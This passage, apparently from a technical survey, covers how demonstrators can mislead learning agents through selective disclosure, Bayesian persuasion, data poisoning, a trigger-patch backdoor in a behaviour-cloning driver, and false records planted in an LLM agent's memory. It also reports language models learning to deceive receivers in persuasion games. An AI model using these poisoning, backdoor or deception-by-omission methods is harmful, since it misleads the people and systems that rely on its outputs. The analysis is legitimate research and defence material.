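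The small numbers depend on the learner's simplicity. Two boards determine the linear learner's choices on every board because it has only two weights. A cloner can also use a large neural network, which could agree with both demonstrations and still do almost anything on the other 15,622 boards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) advises engineers to choose a model expressive enough for the expert's behaviour but not so complex that it overfits. It also names covariate shift, in which a cloner ends up in situations unlike those in its training data, as a main obstacle to trusting such policies. Covariate shift is an obstacle for a manipulator too, because the learner may not behave as the manipulator wanted in those situations.

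### What the teacher must know about the learner

In all these results, the teacher knows how the learner learns. An example from Zhu and colleagues shows why this matters. A teacher wants to convey the line $y = \theta^* x$. If the learner fits its line by ordinary least squares, one true point is enough. But if the learner uses ridge regression, which shrinks its estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on a setting $\lambda$, the same point produces a line that is too flat. With $\theta^* = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and a point at $x = 1$, the true value $y = 2$ yields a slope of 1, so the teacher has to show $y = 4$ to convey a slope of 2. A helpful teacher may therefore have to falsify an example, but if the learner actually uses ordinary least squares, the false example will teach a slope of 4. A teacher that doesn't know $\lambda$ cannot convey the slope exactly, though it can improve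 its guess by asking the learner test questions.

The learner may also not see everything the teacher sees. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell, and looks for a policy that visits that cell as often as the teacher does. Going left and moving between the first two cells matches the teacher equally well on that measure, but is the worst possible outcome. The teacher does better in the worst case by demonstrating a poorer policy, one that moves between the middle cell and the cell to its right. The mirror image of that policy averages −0.25 a step in the long run, compared with −0.75 for the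 mirror image of the best policy.

Haug and colleagues measure this exposure by what they call the teaching risk. If the learner sees the features only through a matrix $A$, and $w^*$ has length 1, the risk is

$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\; \|v\| \le 1} w^{*\top} v.$$

The risk $\rho$ is large if the reward varies along directions that the learner cannot detect. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in the features it sees, the true performance of the two can differ by at most $\rho$ times the distance between their full feature counts. In the five-cell row, all the reward lies in cells that the learner cannot tell apart, so $\rho$ has its maximum value of 1. Haug and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by giving the learner more features, such as an extra sensor. A demonstrator that the learner merely watches cannot add features, so a mismatch leaves the demonstrator with less control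 over the outcome.

A teacher that can observe the learner's progress needs to know less in advance. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) compares two such teachers in a simple driving simulator. The "omniscient" teacher knows the learner's current parameters and update rule, and always picks the demonstration that will move those parameters closest to the target. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the number of demonstrations this teacher needs grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in reward, so each halving of the shortfall takes about the same number of extra demonstrations. The "blackbox" teacher doesn't know the update rule. Every five rounds, it tests the learner five times from each starting state, and it shows the drive on which the learner's expected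 reward differs most from the teacher's. Both taught much faster than a teacher that picked drives at random.

The blackbox teacher failed when the learner's model was too simple. In one version of the simulator, driving in the carpool lane earned a reward, but a penalty if police were present. A learner that only adds up separate weights for the lane and the police cannot represent this. The blackbox teacher kept demonstrating this task because the gap there stayed largest, and the learner ended up worse overall than a learner shown random drives.

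Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, reduced the required knowledge further. Their teacher shows the trajectory that maximizes

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{learner}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

that is, one that is likely under the target policy but that the learner would be unlikely to produce. The teacher needs the learner's current policy, but neither its update rule nor the true reward. The same rule works for learners that infer rewards and for cloners, although the proof of fast convergence covers only the former. In the driving simulator, it taught a reward-inferring learner faster than Brown and Niekum's set-cover method, which fixes its whole selection in advance. It remained competitive when the teacher could check the learner's policy only once every 40 rounds. This matters for steering, because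 an agent that shares an environment with a learner can often watch what the learner does, while it would rarely have access to the learner's code.

### The same equations as an attack

Like the spammer who shifts a filter's threshold, an attacker can use this mathematics by substituting its own target. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, made the connection explicit. In a training-set attack, also known as data poisoning, an attacker alters a learner's training data $D_0$ into some other data $D$ so that the learner arrives at a model that suits the attacker. The attacker solves

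$$\min_D\; R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0),$$

where $\hat\theta_D$ is the model that the learner fits to the altered data, $R_A$ measures how far that model is from what the attacker wants, and $E_A$ measures the effort of altering the data. This is the demonstrator's problem with the signs reversed, so that $R_A$ stands for lost utility and $E_A$ for the cost of the display.

Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, which they call a strong assumption. When the learner's optimization problem is convex, meaning it has no misleading local optima, they replace it with the equations its solution must satisfy. The attacker can then calculate how the fitted model responds to a small change in each data point, and adjust the data step by step. In one test, they altered measurements of 1,600 wines so that only alcohol would appear to predict quality. The optimized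 attack reached its target with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack. In another, they made a spam filter ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for the simpler attack.

A third example shows how the definition of effort changes the attack. The number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year fell by about 0.1 days a year from 1900 to 2000, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If effort is the sum of the squared changes to the data, the attack that takes the least effort spreads small changes over the whole century and alters no year by more than about 5 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters only one year, but by about 170 days, which anyone looking at the data would notice. An attacker worried about inspection would therefore prefer many small changes.

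This method of gradual adjustment cannot handle attacks that involve discrete choices. A companion paper, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), recasts a family of NP-hard attack problems so that each further change to the data brings diminishing returns. Greedy selection then has a performance guarantee, for much the same reason that it works for a teacher choosing trajectories.

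Kamalaruban and colleagues write that the speed of teaching in their result suggests the learner is brittle against adversarial attacks. They did not test an attack, and their proof assumes the teacher has suitable demonstrations available, which a manipulator may not have.

### Targets out of reach

Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, which must label each example correctly, from a lying one, which may attach any label. They also distinguish a teacher that can construct new examples from one that must choose from an existing pool. In the threshold problem, an honest teacher cannot make a consistent learner settle on a false threshold, however unhelpful its examples, because correct labels never rule out the true threshold. A lying teacher can teach any threshold it chooses with only two points.

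Suppose a demonstrator always acts optimally for its true weights $w^*$ and can only choose which of its trajectories to show. If the learner's features can express the true reward, the demonstrator can leave the learner uncertain but cannot force it into a policy that is suboptimal under $w^*$. This is because $w^*$ satisfies every inequality the learner derives from those trajectories, so it stays in the cone of weights consistent with them, whichever trajectories the demonstrator selects. Similarly, every genuine record shown to a cloner agrees with the demonstrator's policy, so no selection of records can rule that policy out if the cloner's model can represent it.

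Suppose a demonstrator on the six-cell grid incurs a penalty of 1 for a white cell and 4 for the grey cell, and wants the learner to cross the grey cell from the top right corner. If it shows only the bottom-row path, the learner has to guess what to do from that corner. To ensure that the learner crosses the grey cell, the demonstrator must cross it too, which raises its discounted penalty by 1.31, from 3.10 to 4.41. This demonstration moves the learner's weights to the other side of the line $w_1 = 2.539\,w_0$. A demonstrator restricted to its own optimal behaviour may also lack a trajectory that teaches the desired policy, even when that policy is harmless. Kamalaruban and colleagues' proof requires the teacher's real trajectories to be "rich" enough to move the learner's parameters close to the desired direction.

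This limit protects a learner only from targets that the demonstrator would not pursue itself. If the demonstrator wants another agent to pursue the demonstrator's own goal, its ordinary behaviour already teaches that goal, even if the goal conflicts with the learner's own reward. The limit also holds only if the learner can see the relevant features. The forager's old trips to patch A were optimal because patch B was under water. If the learner can see the flood in the records, it can explain the trips without concluding anything about dry days. If it can't, the true reward no longer fits what it sees, and genuine, optimal behaviour can lead it to conclude that A is the better patch.

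## How far can an agent mislead by showing only real behaviour?

That limit applies to a demonstrator whose every recorded action was optimal. Many agents also have genuine records of poor actions, because they were exploring or because somebody paid them to take risks, and some of those actions turned out well by luck. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.3 and −5 otherwise, while a safe action always gives 1. The risky action averages $0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 5 = -0.5$, which is 1.5 less than the safe one. A demonstrator trying to get the learner to take the risk shows only the runs that earned 10. Every record is true, yet a learner that averages the rewards it sees will value the risky action at 10. A behaviour cloner ignores rewards but also learns to take the risky action, since every record it gets contains that action.

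The demonstrator needs ten attempts on average to get three successes, and so earns 15 units less than it would by playing safe, unless it already has old records to show. An engineer can create the same bias by accident. The shared store of trajectories described earlier kept only successful runs. In tasks that depend partly on luck, this filter removes the records that would show how often a method fails.

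A learner that tries the risky action for itself will probably see through this display quickly, because it has a 70% chance of losing 5 on the first try. The demonstrator can be more careful and hide only some of the failures. If it shows every success and a share $h$ of the failures, the success rate among the records is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7h}.$$

The risky action looks better than the safe one once this rate exceeds 40%, which happens when $h$ is below $9/14$, or about 64%. From 1,000 attempts, the demonstrator could show all 300 successes and almost 450 of the 700 failures. A learner would then see more failures than successes and still be misled. It would need about 84 tries of its own before a true rate of 30% was two standard errors below 40%, and its total payoff from those tries would be 126 units lower on average than from playing safe.

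### Assuming the worst

This kind of selection can fail in a classic economic model. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He may conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them, for instance because the law requires truth in advertising. If communication is costless and the buyer can detect that he is withholding something, she assumes that it is very unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) introduced a similar disclosure game.

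The argument, often called unravelling, works in steps. Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator tried the risky action ten times, and considers every total from 0 to 10 successes equally likely. The demonstrator can show its complete record, which the learner can verify, or show nothing. The higher the learner believes the total to be, the more often it will use the risky action, and the demonstrator wants it to use that action as much as possible.

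| Totals still hidden | Learner's estimate if it sees nothing | Totals worth showing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 3 to 5 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

If all demonstrators hid their records, the learner would estimate 5 successes, so those with 6 or more would gain by showing theirs. Once they do, a hidden record can contain at most 5 successes, and the estimate drops to 2.5. Demonstrators with 3, 4 or 5 successes then gain by showing theirs too, and this continues until a hidden record must have no successes.

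The same reasoning applies to a partial display. A learner that knows of ten attempts but sees only three, all successful, can count the seven missing attempts as failures and estimate a success rate of 30%. This estimate is correct if the demonstrator has hidden only failures. The learner must know that the missing attempts exist, but it doesn't have to inspect them or understand the demonstrator's motives in detail.

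### Where the unravelling stops

Three successes could come from three attempts or from thirty, and a learner that doesn't know the number cannot count what is missing. Suppose half of all demonstrators never tried the risky action. The learner cannot distinguish them from those that are hiding a bad record, and has no reason to expect anything other than the average of 5 successes where nobody has tried. Demonstrators with poor totals can now hide among those with nothing to show. The process stops with totals of 0 to 4 hidden, and the learner's estimate when it sees nothing is

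$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times 5 + \tfrac1{22}(0+1+2+3+4)}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac5{22}} \approx 4.06.$$

A demonstrator with 4 successes in ten attempts does slightly better by staying silent, while one with 5 does better by showing its record. If a demonstrator whose ten attempts all failed stays silent, the learner treats it as if slightly more than four had succeeded, and the risk starts to look worthwhile at 40%. The learner's reasoning is sound, and its estimate is right on average across all demonstrators who show nothing.

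The learner could still assume the worst about missing records, but this can make it choose a worse action when records are missing for innocent reasons. Suppose an action succeeded in six of ten attempts, but a disk failure left records of only three successes and two failures. A learner that counts the five missing attempts as failures will estimate a success rate of 30%. It will then avoid this action, which is worth 4 a round, and choose one worth 1.

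The unravelling also stops early if showing a record uses resources. Suppose that all demonstrators have records again, but that showing one uses resources worth as much to the demonstrator as two extra successes in the learner's estimate. If the learner starts with an estimate of 5 for demonstrators who show nothing, only those with 8 or more successes gain by showing their records. The estimate for the rest then falls to 3.5, so those with 6 or 7 show theirs too. It falls again to 2.5, so those with 5 do the same, and it settles at 2. A demonstrator with 4 successes would gain only as much as it used, so it has no reason to show its record, and neither do those with fewer.

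Consulting more demonstrators may not solve this. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, one sender's disclosure can reduce another's incentive to disclose, and adding senders can leave the receiver worse off. When hiding or falsifying information is costly instead, each sender reveals more as the others do.

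The argument also requires the audience to draw the sceptical conclusion, and people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown, at least without repeated feedback. Senders took advantage of this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. A behaviour cloner corrects even less for missing records, because nothing in its training objective refers to records it did not receive.

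### What children make of an omission

A learner that trusts its teacher may draw the opposite conclusion from a missing record. In a 2011 study described in MIT News' *The whole truth*, a teacher showed children one function of a toy that had four. The children mostly explored that function, apparently assuming there was nothing else to find. Children who got no instruction explored more and found more of the functions. The assumption is sensible when the teacher is helpful and knowledgeable, since such a teacher would have shown anything else worth knowing, but it also allows a teacher with something to hide to mislead very effectively by omission.

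*Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014) tested whether children notice when a teacher leaves something out. Six- and seven-year-olds first explored a toy until they knew everything it did. Some had a toy with a wind-up mechanism, lights, a spinning globe and music, while others had a nearly identical toy with only the wind-up mechanism. Both groups then saw the same demonstration, in which a teacher puppet showed another puppet only the wind-up mechanism. Children who knew that the teacher had left out three functions rated him much less helpful, a difference that *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) gives as 1.1 standard deviations.

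In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one of a new toy's four functions. The children who had caught him omitting things explored the new toy more thoroughly than those who had seen a complete demonstration. They didn't know what he was leaving out this time, so they could not correct for it directly. Instead, they relied more on what they could find out for themselves, which the learner in the foraging example failed to do.

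This ability depends on having something to compare the display with. The children in the 2014 study knew what the toy could do before they judged the teacher. Gweon and Asaba found that four- and five-year-olds rated an incomplete teacher lower only if they had seen a fully informative one first. They attribute this to young children's difficulty in thinking of what the teacher could have shown instead. *Not by number alone* adds the teacher's knowledge to the comparison, using a Bayesian model that estimates how carefully a teacher chose his demonstrations given what he knew. A teacher who has never found the music button has omitted nothing he could have shown. A learner has the same difficulty judging a silent demonstrator when it can't tell whether the demonstrator ever tried the risky action.

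### Misleading a learner that knows the rule

Scepticism works against a demonstrator that looks at its records before deciding what to show. A demonstrator may do better by committing itself beforehand. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a sender who publicly chooses how to produce evidence and must then report whatever results. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full results.

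Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. An investigation that established the truth every time would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share $x$ of the innocent ones. The judge convicts if an incriminating result makes guilt at least as likely as innocence:

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x} \ge 0.5$$

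The largest share that satisfies this is $x = 3/7$. Incriminating results then occur with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants. The judge does so knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge's beliefs are correct throughout. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 after an incriminating result and at 0 after any other, which averages to $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rational updating restricts the sender only by requiring this average to equal the prior probability of guilt. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting at 0.5. He makes the incriminating result just strong enough to reach that point, and he loses nothing when another result convinces her of innocence, because she would have acquitted anyway.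 She decides correctly 70% of the time, as often as if she had ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

A demonstrator can do the same by choosing the conditions of a trial. Suppose the risky action pays 10 in the 30% of rounds when conditions are good and loses 5 in the rest. Before each round, the demonstrator runs a trial in front of the learner and always shows the result. The trial succeeds in every good round, but the demonstrator has made it easy enough that it also succeeds in 64% of bad rounds. A success then means a 40% chance that conditions are good, which is just enough for the learner to take the risk if it breaks ties in the demonstrator's favour. It does so in 75% of rounds and earns 1 on average, the same as if it had never watched. A trial that succeeded only in good rounds would have let it earn $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 1 = 3.7$.

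The demonstrator here hides no results, so demanding complete records would not help the learner. Its choice of trial has already limited what those records can show, much as the starting corner did on the six-cell grid. The learner could protect itself only by choosing the trial or finding another source of evidence. The demonstrator also needs a way to commit to reporting every result, because if it could secretly drop failed trials after seeing them, the learner would have reason to distrust the successes too.

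### Persuasion between language models

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had language models play the prosecutor's game and two similar games in ordinary prose. In one, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and gains 1 point for every student hired. The employer gains 1 point for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. In theory, the professor can recommend all the strong students and up to half of the weak ones before the employer stops following the recommendations, which raises the share hired from a third to two thirds. In the third game, police announce which stretches of road they patrol.

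Both players used the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and Li and colleagues optimized the players' prompts rather than their weights. A sender's strategy was an instruction about style, such as using a positive tone. In each iteration, a language model proposed new instructions that would do well against the opponent's current mix of instructions, and the program added them to the pool and recalculated the mix. Li and colleagues imitated commitment by listing in the receiver's prompt the sender's styles and how often it used each one.

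In the version closest to the theory, another model reduced each message to a yes or no. After 10 iterations, the amount players could still gain by switching to their best responses had fallen to about 0.1, averaged over 20 runs. In the theoretical solution to the courtroom game, the prosecutor earns 0.6 points a case, compared with 0.3 for full honesty. Li and colleagues report that the senders learned when to disclose everything and when to withhold information or deceive. The senders described strong students and guilty defendants truthfully, as the theory predicts, and misled the receiver about some of the others.

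This tests omission only loosely, because the messages were not limited to true records. The prompts allowed senders to conceal or confuse, and in the letters even to invent facts. Another model rated how well each message obscured the truth, and the sender revised it before the next step. The result therefore concerns what models can do under instruction. Commitment is central to the theory, but when Li and colleagues removed it, the rate of lying hardly changed. They suggest this may be because a sender that plays repeatedly has a reputation to protect anyway.

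In another version, the same two players met for five rounds and the receiver remembered what had happened. Early in training, the senders were mostly honest, but they then learned that deception benefited them. When they deceived too often, the receivers retaliated, and the senders settled at a fairly low rate of deception. A receiver that can ignore the sender has some bargaining power, which the judge in the original example lacks because she faces a single case.

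### Correcting for what is missing

Often, the records are a biased sample even though nobody is trying to persuade anyone. For example, a website may display purchases more often than decisions not to buy. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) models a long line of agents who each receive a private clue, see some of their predecessors' choices, and then choose for themselves. The chance that a choice is displayed depends on what the choice was, and all the agents know these odds. Each agent cares only about its own payoff, so none has a reason to mislead later agents.

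If the odds are the same for all predecessors, the correction is simple. Divide the number of times each action appears by its chance of being displayed:

$$\tilde p(a) = \frac{N_a}{q_a\, n}$$

Here $N_a$ is the number of displayed choices of action $a$, $q_a$ is the chance of display, and $n$ is the number of predecessors. Suppose 1,000 agents have chosen, and the display includes 80% of risky choices but only 20% of safe ones. A newcomer who sees 240 risky and 140 safe choices might conclude that 63% of its predecessors took the risk. Dividing each count by its chance of display gives $240/0.8 = 300$ risky choices and $140/0.2 = 700$ safe ones, so the true share is 30%. If safe choices never appeared, the newcomer could still work out their number, $1{,}000 - 300 = 700$.

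That last step works only if at most one action is invisible. With two, the newcomer would know how many predecessors had chosen the two combined, but not how many had chosen each. Zhao proves that, with at most one invisible action, agents' payoffs approach what they would earn if they knew the truth. A newcomer who imitates the corrected shares does about as well as the average predecessor, and its own clue lets it do better. The proof assumes that clues can occasionally be strong enough to outweigh what the crowd suggests, which excludes the familiar case of a herd whose members copy one another forever.

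When agents can also see whose choices are missing, the odds may differ from one predecessor to the next. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the second-smallest chance of display, across all the actions that predecessor $i$ might have taken, to an agent at position $t$. Learning succeeds if, for every fixed $K$,

$$\prod_{i=K+1}^{t-1}(1-\rho_{i,t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The second-smallest chance matters because a gap in the record can indicate the action least often displayed. In Zhao's example, an agent can see only its immediate predecessor, and only if that predecessor chose action 1, so a blank means the predecessor must have chosen action 0. For two actions, under somewhat stronger assumptions about the clues, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

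But reading blanks this way can go wrong if the agents are slightly mistaken about the odds. Suppose they believe that action 1 always appears, when in fact it appears 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, action 1 leaves a blank, and the next agent takes the blank as proof of action 0. Zhao shows that for any error, however small, there are display rules that make such misreadings keep recurring, so that learning fails. This means that wrong choices never die out, though they may be rare. The result doesn't imply that every display rule is this fragile. In the counting example, a newcomer that thought 25% of safe choices appeared would estimate 560 of them instead of 700. If it knew it had 1,000 predecessors, it would also notice that 300 and 560 don't add up to 1,000.

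The same arithmetic applies to successes and failures. A learner that knows how likely each is to be shown can recover the true success rate from enough genuine records, provided both sometimes appear. If one never appears, the learner also needs to know the number of attempts. A learner that knows the number of attempts but not these probabilities can count every missing record as a failure. This gives the lowest success rate consistent with the records, which is the true rate if the demonstrator hid only failures.

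A self-interested demonstrator has no reason to keep the odds of showing each kind of choice fixed. If it knows that the learner multiplies safe choices by 5 and risky ones by 1.25, it can show all 300 risky choices and only 20 of the safe ones. A learner that doesn't know the total will estimate 375 risky choices and 100 safe ones, and conclude that 79% chose the risk. The correction also fails when the selection depends on something missing from the records, such as the flood that caused the forager's old trips to patch A, even if the learner sees every trip and knows how many there were.

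## What do falsified demonstrations do to a learner?

A demonstrator that falsifies trajectories is not bound by the limits on genuine records, because it can show behaviour it would never otherwise choose. In the threshold problem, a lying teacher needs only two points to mislead the learner, but that learner sees no other data. Falsified demonstrations are usually mixed with many genuine ones, so the damage depends on how the learner combines the two.

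### One demonstration in ten

Brown and Niekum's learner treats every demonstrated choice as optimal. A widely used alternative, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, allows for mistakes. It assumes that the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ grows exponentially with the reward it earns:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\big(w^\top \phi(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features of every step in the trajectory, $w$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The learner adjusts $w$ until its policy would produce the same average feature counts as the demonstrations. Random mistakes do limited harm because they don't push the weights in any particular direction.

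*Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) studies an attack in which a malicious demonstrator supplies a share $\delta$ of the data. The attacker demonstrates the policy that earns the least true reward among those whose average feature counts lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the genuine expert's. The limit $\varepsilon$ represents the need to resemble the expert to avoid detection.

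Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, a master's thesis on the same attack, proves that no other demonstrations within the limit would do more harm. The learner matches the average feature counts of the mixed data, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those counts. The true value $V$ of the learned policy is therefore also an average:

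$$V_{\text{learned}} = (1-\delta)\,V_{\text{expert}} + \delta\,V_{\text{malicious}}$$

The loss is $\delta\,(V_{\text{expert}} - V_{\text{malicious}})$. Because the two sets of feature counts differ by at most $\varepsilon$, this loss cannot exceed $\delta\,\varepsilon\,\|w^*\|$, where $w^*$ is the vector of true weights. Halving either the share $\delta$ or the permitted distance $\varepsilon$ halves this maximum.

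Alipanah tested the attack in two simulated grids. In CliffWorld, the start and the goal lie at opposite ends of a row with a cliff between them, and the safe route goes around the cliff. An agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff cell and loses 1 for each move. Each trajectory lasts ten moves. The learner received 1,000 trajectories. With $\delta$ at 10%, 900 came from a nearly optimal expert and 100 from the attacker. The learner inferred a reward from them and trained a new policy on it. Alipanah then measured the true reward this policy collected, averaged over 30 repetitions. As a baseline, Alipanah replaced the malicious trajectories with random ones subject to the same limit on distance from the expert.

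The final policy lost up to three times as much reward with 10% malicious trajectories as with 10% random ones. In CliffWorld, 10% malicious trajectories did about as much harm as 50% random ones. If harm grew in proportion to the share of trajectories, malicious ones would be about five times as harmful as random ones in CliffWorld, rather than at most three. Either random trajectories did less than proportional harm at high shares, or the two comparisons used different values of $\varepsilon$.

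The conference poster *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) reports a loss of about 10 points in CliffWorld, from a normal score in the mid-teens. A loss of that size requires the loosest limit in the thesis, $\varepsilon = 10$. At that setting, learning from malicious trajectories alone lowered the score to about −80, and a tenth of the way from the mid-teens to −80 is roughly 10 points, as the formula predicts. But if each cell counts as one feature, a trajectory that walks into the cliff and stays there differs from the expert's by only about 10, so this limit hardly constrains the attacker. Such a trajectory would be obvious to anyone who looked at it.

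The attack is much weaker when the attacker has to imitate the expert closely. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, even a data set containing only malicious trajectories left the final policy with about half its normal score. By the formula, a 10% share would lower the score by less than one point. The attacker therefore has to give up most of the damage to remain hard to detect, at least by a defender who compares feature counts.

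In the second grid, Four Rooms, the agent has 50 moves to get through narrow passages, and the one hazardous cell carries a penalty of only 3 points. Damage grew more gradually there, though malicious trajectories still did more harm than random ones. Alipanah suggests that a few bad visits matter less in a longer trajectory, and that a larger grid makes it harder to find deviations that consistently mislead the learner.

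These results describe a worst case. To solve the optimization problem in the thesis, the attacker must know the environment's dynamics, the true reward weights and the expert's behaviour, although a web page about the conference paper calls the attack "black-box". Alipanah also tested only one algorithm, in grids small enough to solve exactly.

### A false weight in a new place

The averaging formula applies to the environment where the demonstrations took place. An inferred reward can do more damage in other environments, because the learner applies a feature's weight wherever that feature occurs. Alipanah tested the final policies only in the grids the demonstrations came from, so the experiments do not measure this damage, but an invented example shows how it works.

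Suppose a learner knows that each step costs 1 and has to infer the penalty for a cell of thin ice. The demonstrations cover a single crossing, where walking over the ice saves two steps, and genuine demonstrators do so 1% of the time. Under the maximum entropy model, the odds of crossing are $e^{w+2}$, where $w$ is the weight of the ice. The learner therefore infers

$$w = \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} - 2 \approx -6.6.$$

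If somebody replaces 10% of the demonstrations with falsified ones that always cross the ice, the share of crossings rises to 10.9% and the inferred weight becomes −4.1.

| How often the learner crosses the ice | Genuine data | 10% falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated crossing, saves two steps | 1% | 11% |
| New crossing, saves five steps | 17% | 71% |

The falsified demonstrations add 10 percentage points at the crossing they show and 54 points at a crossing that no demonstration covered. If the learner instead always takes the route with the highest inferred reward, it crosses wherever the ice saves at least five steps, rather than the seven it would require with genuine data. This learner makes no mistake at the demonstrated crossing, because saving two steps is too little under either weight, so a developer who tested it only there would conclude that it had learned correctly.

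A behaviour cloner has no reward weights to carry over to a new crossing, so its behaviour there depends on how its network generalizes. This makes the effect of a falsified demonstration harder to predict. But an attacker can make a cloner fail only in situations that its developer never tests.

### A driver that passes its tests

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, did this in a simulated car-racing game. The demonstrator was a program that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The cloner had to predict, from an image of the track, which of five actions the demonstrator took. Kalra and colleagues left every recorded action unchanged but added a small patch to 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole data set.

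Such an attack creates a backdoor, a hidden response that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. It works because the demonstrator accelerated in every image with a patch, but in a little under half of all images. A network that learns to accelerate when it sees the patch therefore makes fewer prediction errors, and a patch in a fixed position is easier to recognize than a bend in the road.

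| Patch added to the training images | Normal driving score | Accelerates when the patch appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 31% |
| Solid colour | 839 | 96% |
| Noise pattern | 837 | 80% |

The poisoned policies drove almost exactly as well as the clean one. Their normal scores stayed close to the clean policy's until the patch was in 70 to 80% of the images that showed acceleration, far more than the attack needed.

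In a second experiment, Kalra and colleagues let the patch appear 100 times during a drive. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score only slightly, from 833 to 795. The average fell to −4,732, with wide variation between drives, when the patch appeared only at moments when the policy assigned a very high probability to an action other than accelerating, such as in a sharp bend. The less conspicuous noise pattern, timed the same way, lowered the score from 858 to 577. A single wrong action at such a moment can take the car into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where a cloner makes further errors.

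An ordinary test drive doesn't reveal the backdoor because the patch never appears in it. Developers also often check a cloner by having it predict the actions in records they kept out of training. If those records come from the same altered data set, this check won't reveal the backdoor either. Every image with a patch is paired with acceleration, so accelerating in response to the patch counts as correct.

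Even a test that happened to include the patch could miss the problem. The 38 points lost to random appearances of the patch are less than two standard errors of the difference, so a tester might easily attribute the loss to chance. Reviewing the demonstrator's driving would not help, because every recorded action was sensible when it was taken. Comparing the images with the originals would expose the edits, but a developer who downloads a data set may not have the originals.

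Kalra and colleagues tested one game and one simple type of network. Their well-timed attack also required access to the policy's action probabilities during the drive, which an attacker may not have.

### Planted successes

Language-model agents that look up past runs can pick up a falsified demonstration without any training. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of successful runs in the memory of a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The agent acquired these records by processing a file that looked like ordinary project documentation. The records presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as proven good practice.

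Ten of the 110 records in the memory (9%) were false, but over 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (48%) were false. The agent looked for records that resembled its current task in wording or meaning, and Srivastava and He had written the false ones to resemble common requests. Kim and colleagues' shared store showed a similar imbalance without any attack.

Srivastava and He measured what the agent retrieved, but not how often it then took the unsafe shortcuts. Xiong and colleagues found that agents closely follow retrieved runs, which suggests that it often would. The test was also small, and Srivastava and He wrote both the false records and the requests.

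*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured every stage from storing a planted memory to acting on it. The planted memories were invented facts about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. They reach the agent the same way demonstrations do, through storage and retrieval, though they are not demonstrations themselves. The researchers tested six models from early 2026, first in conversations and then in tasks where the model used tools. Half of the later requests were closely related to the planted memory.

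| | Conversation, related | Conversation, distant | Tool use, related | Tool use, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Model acted on it, if retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% | 60–89% | 6–17% |
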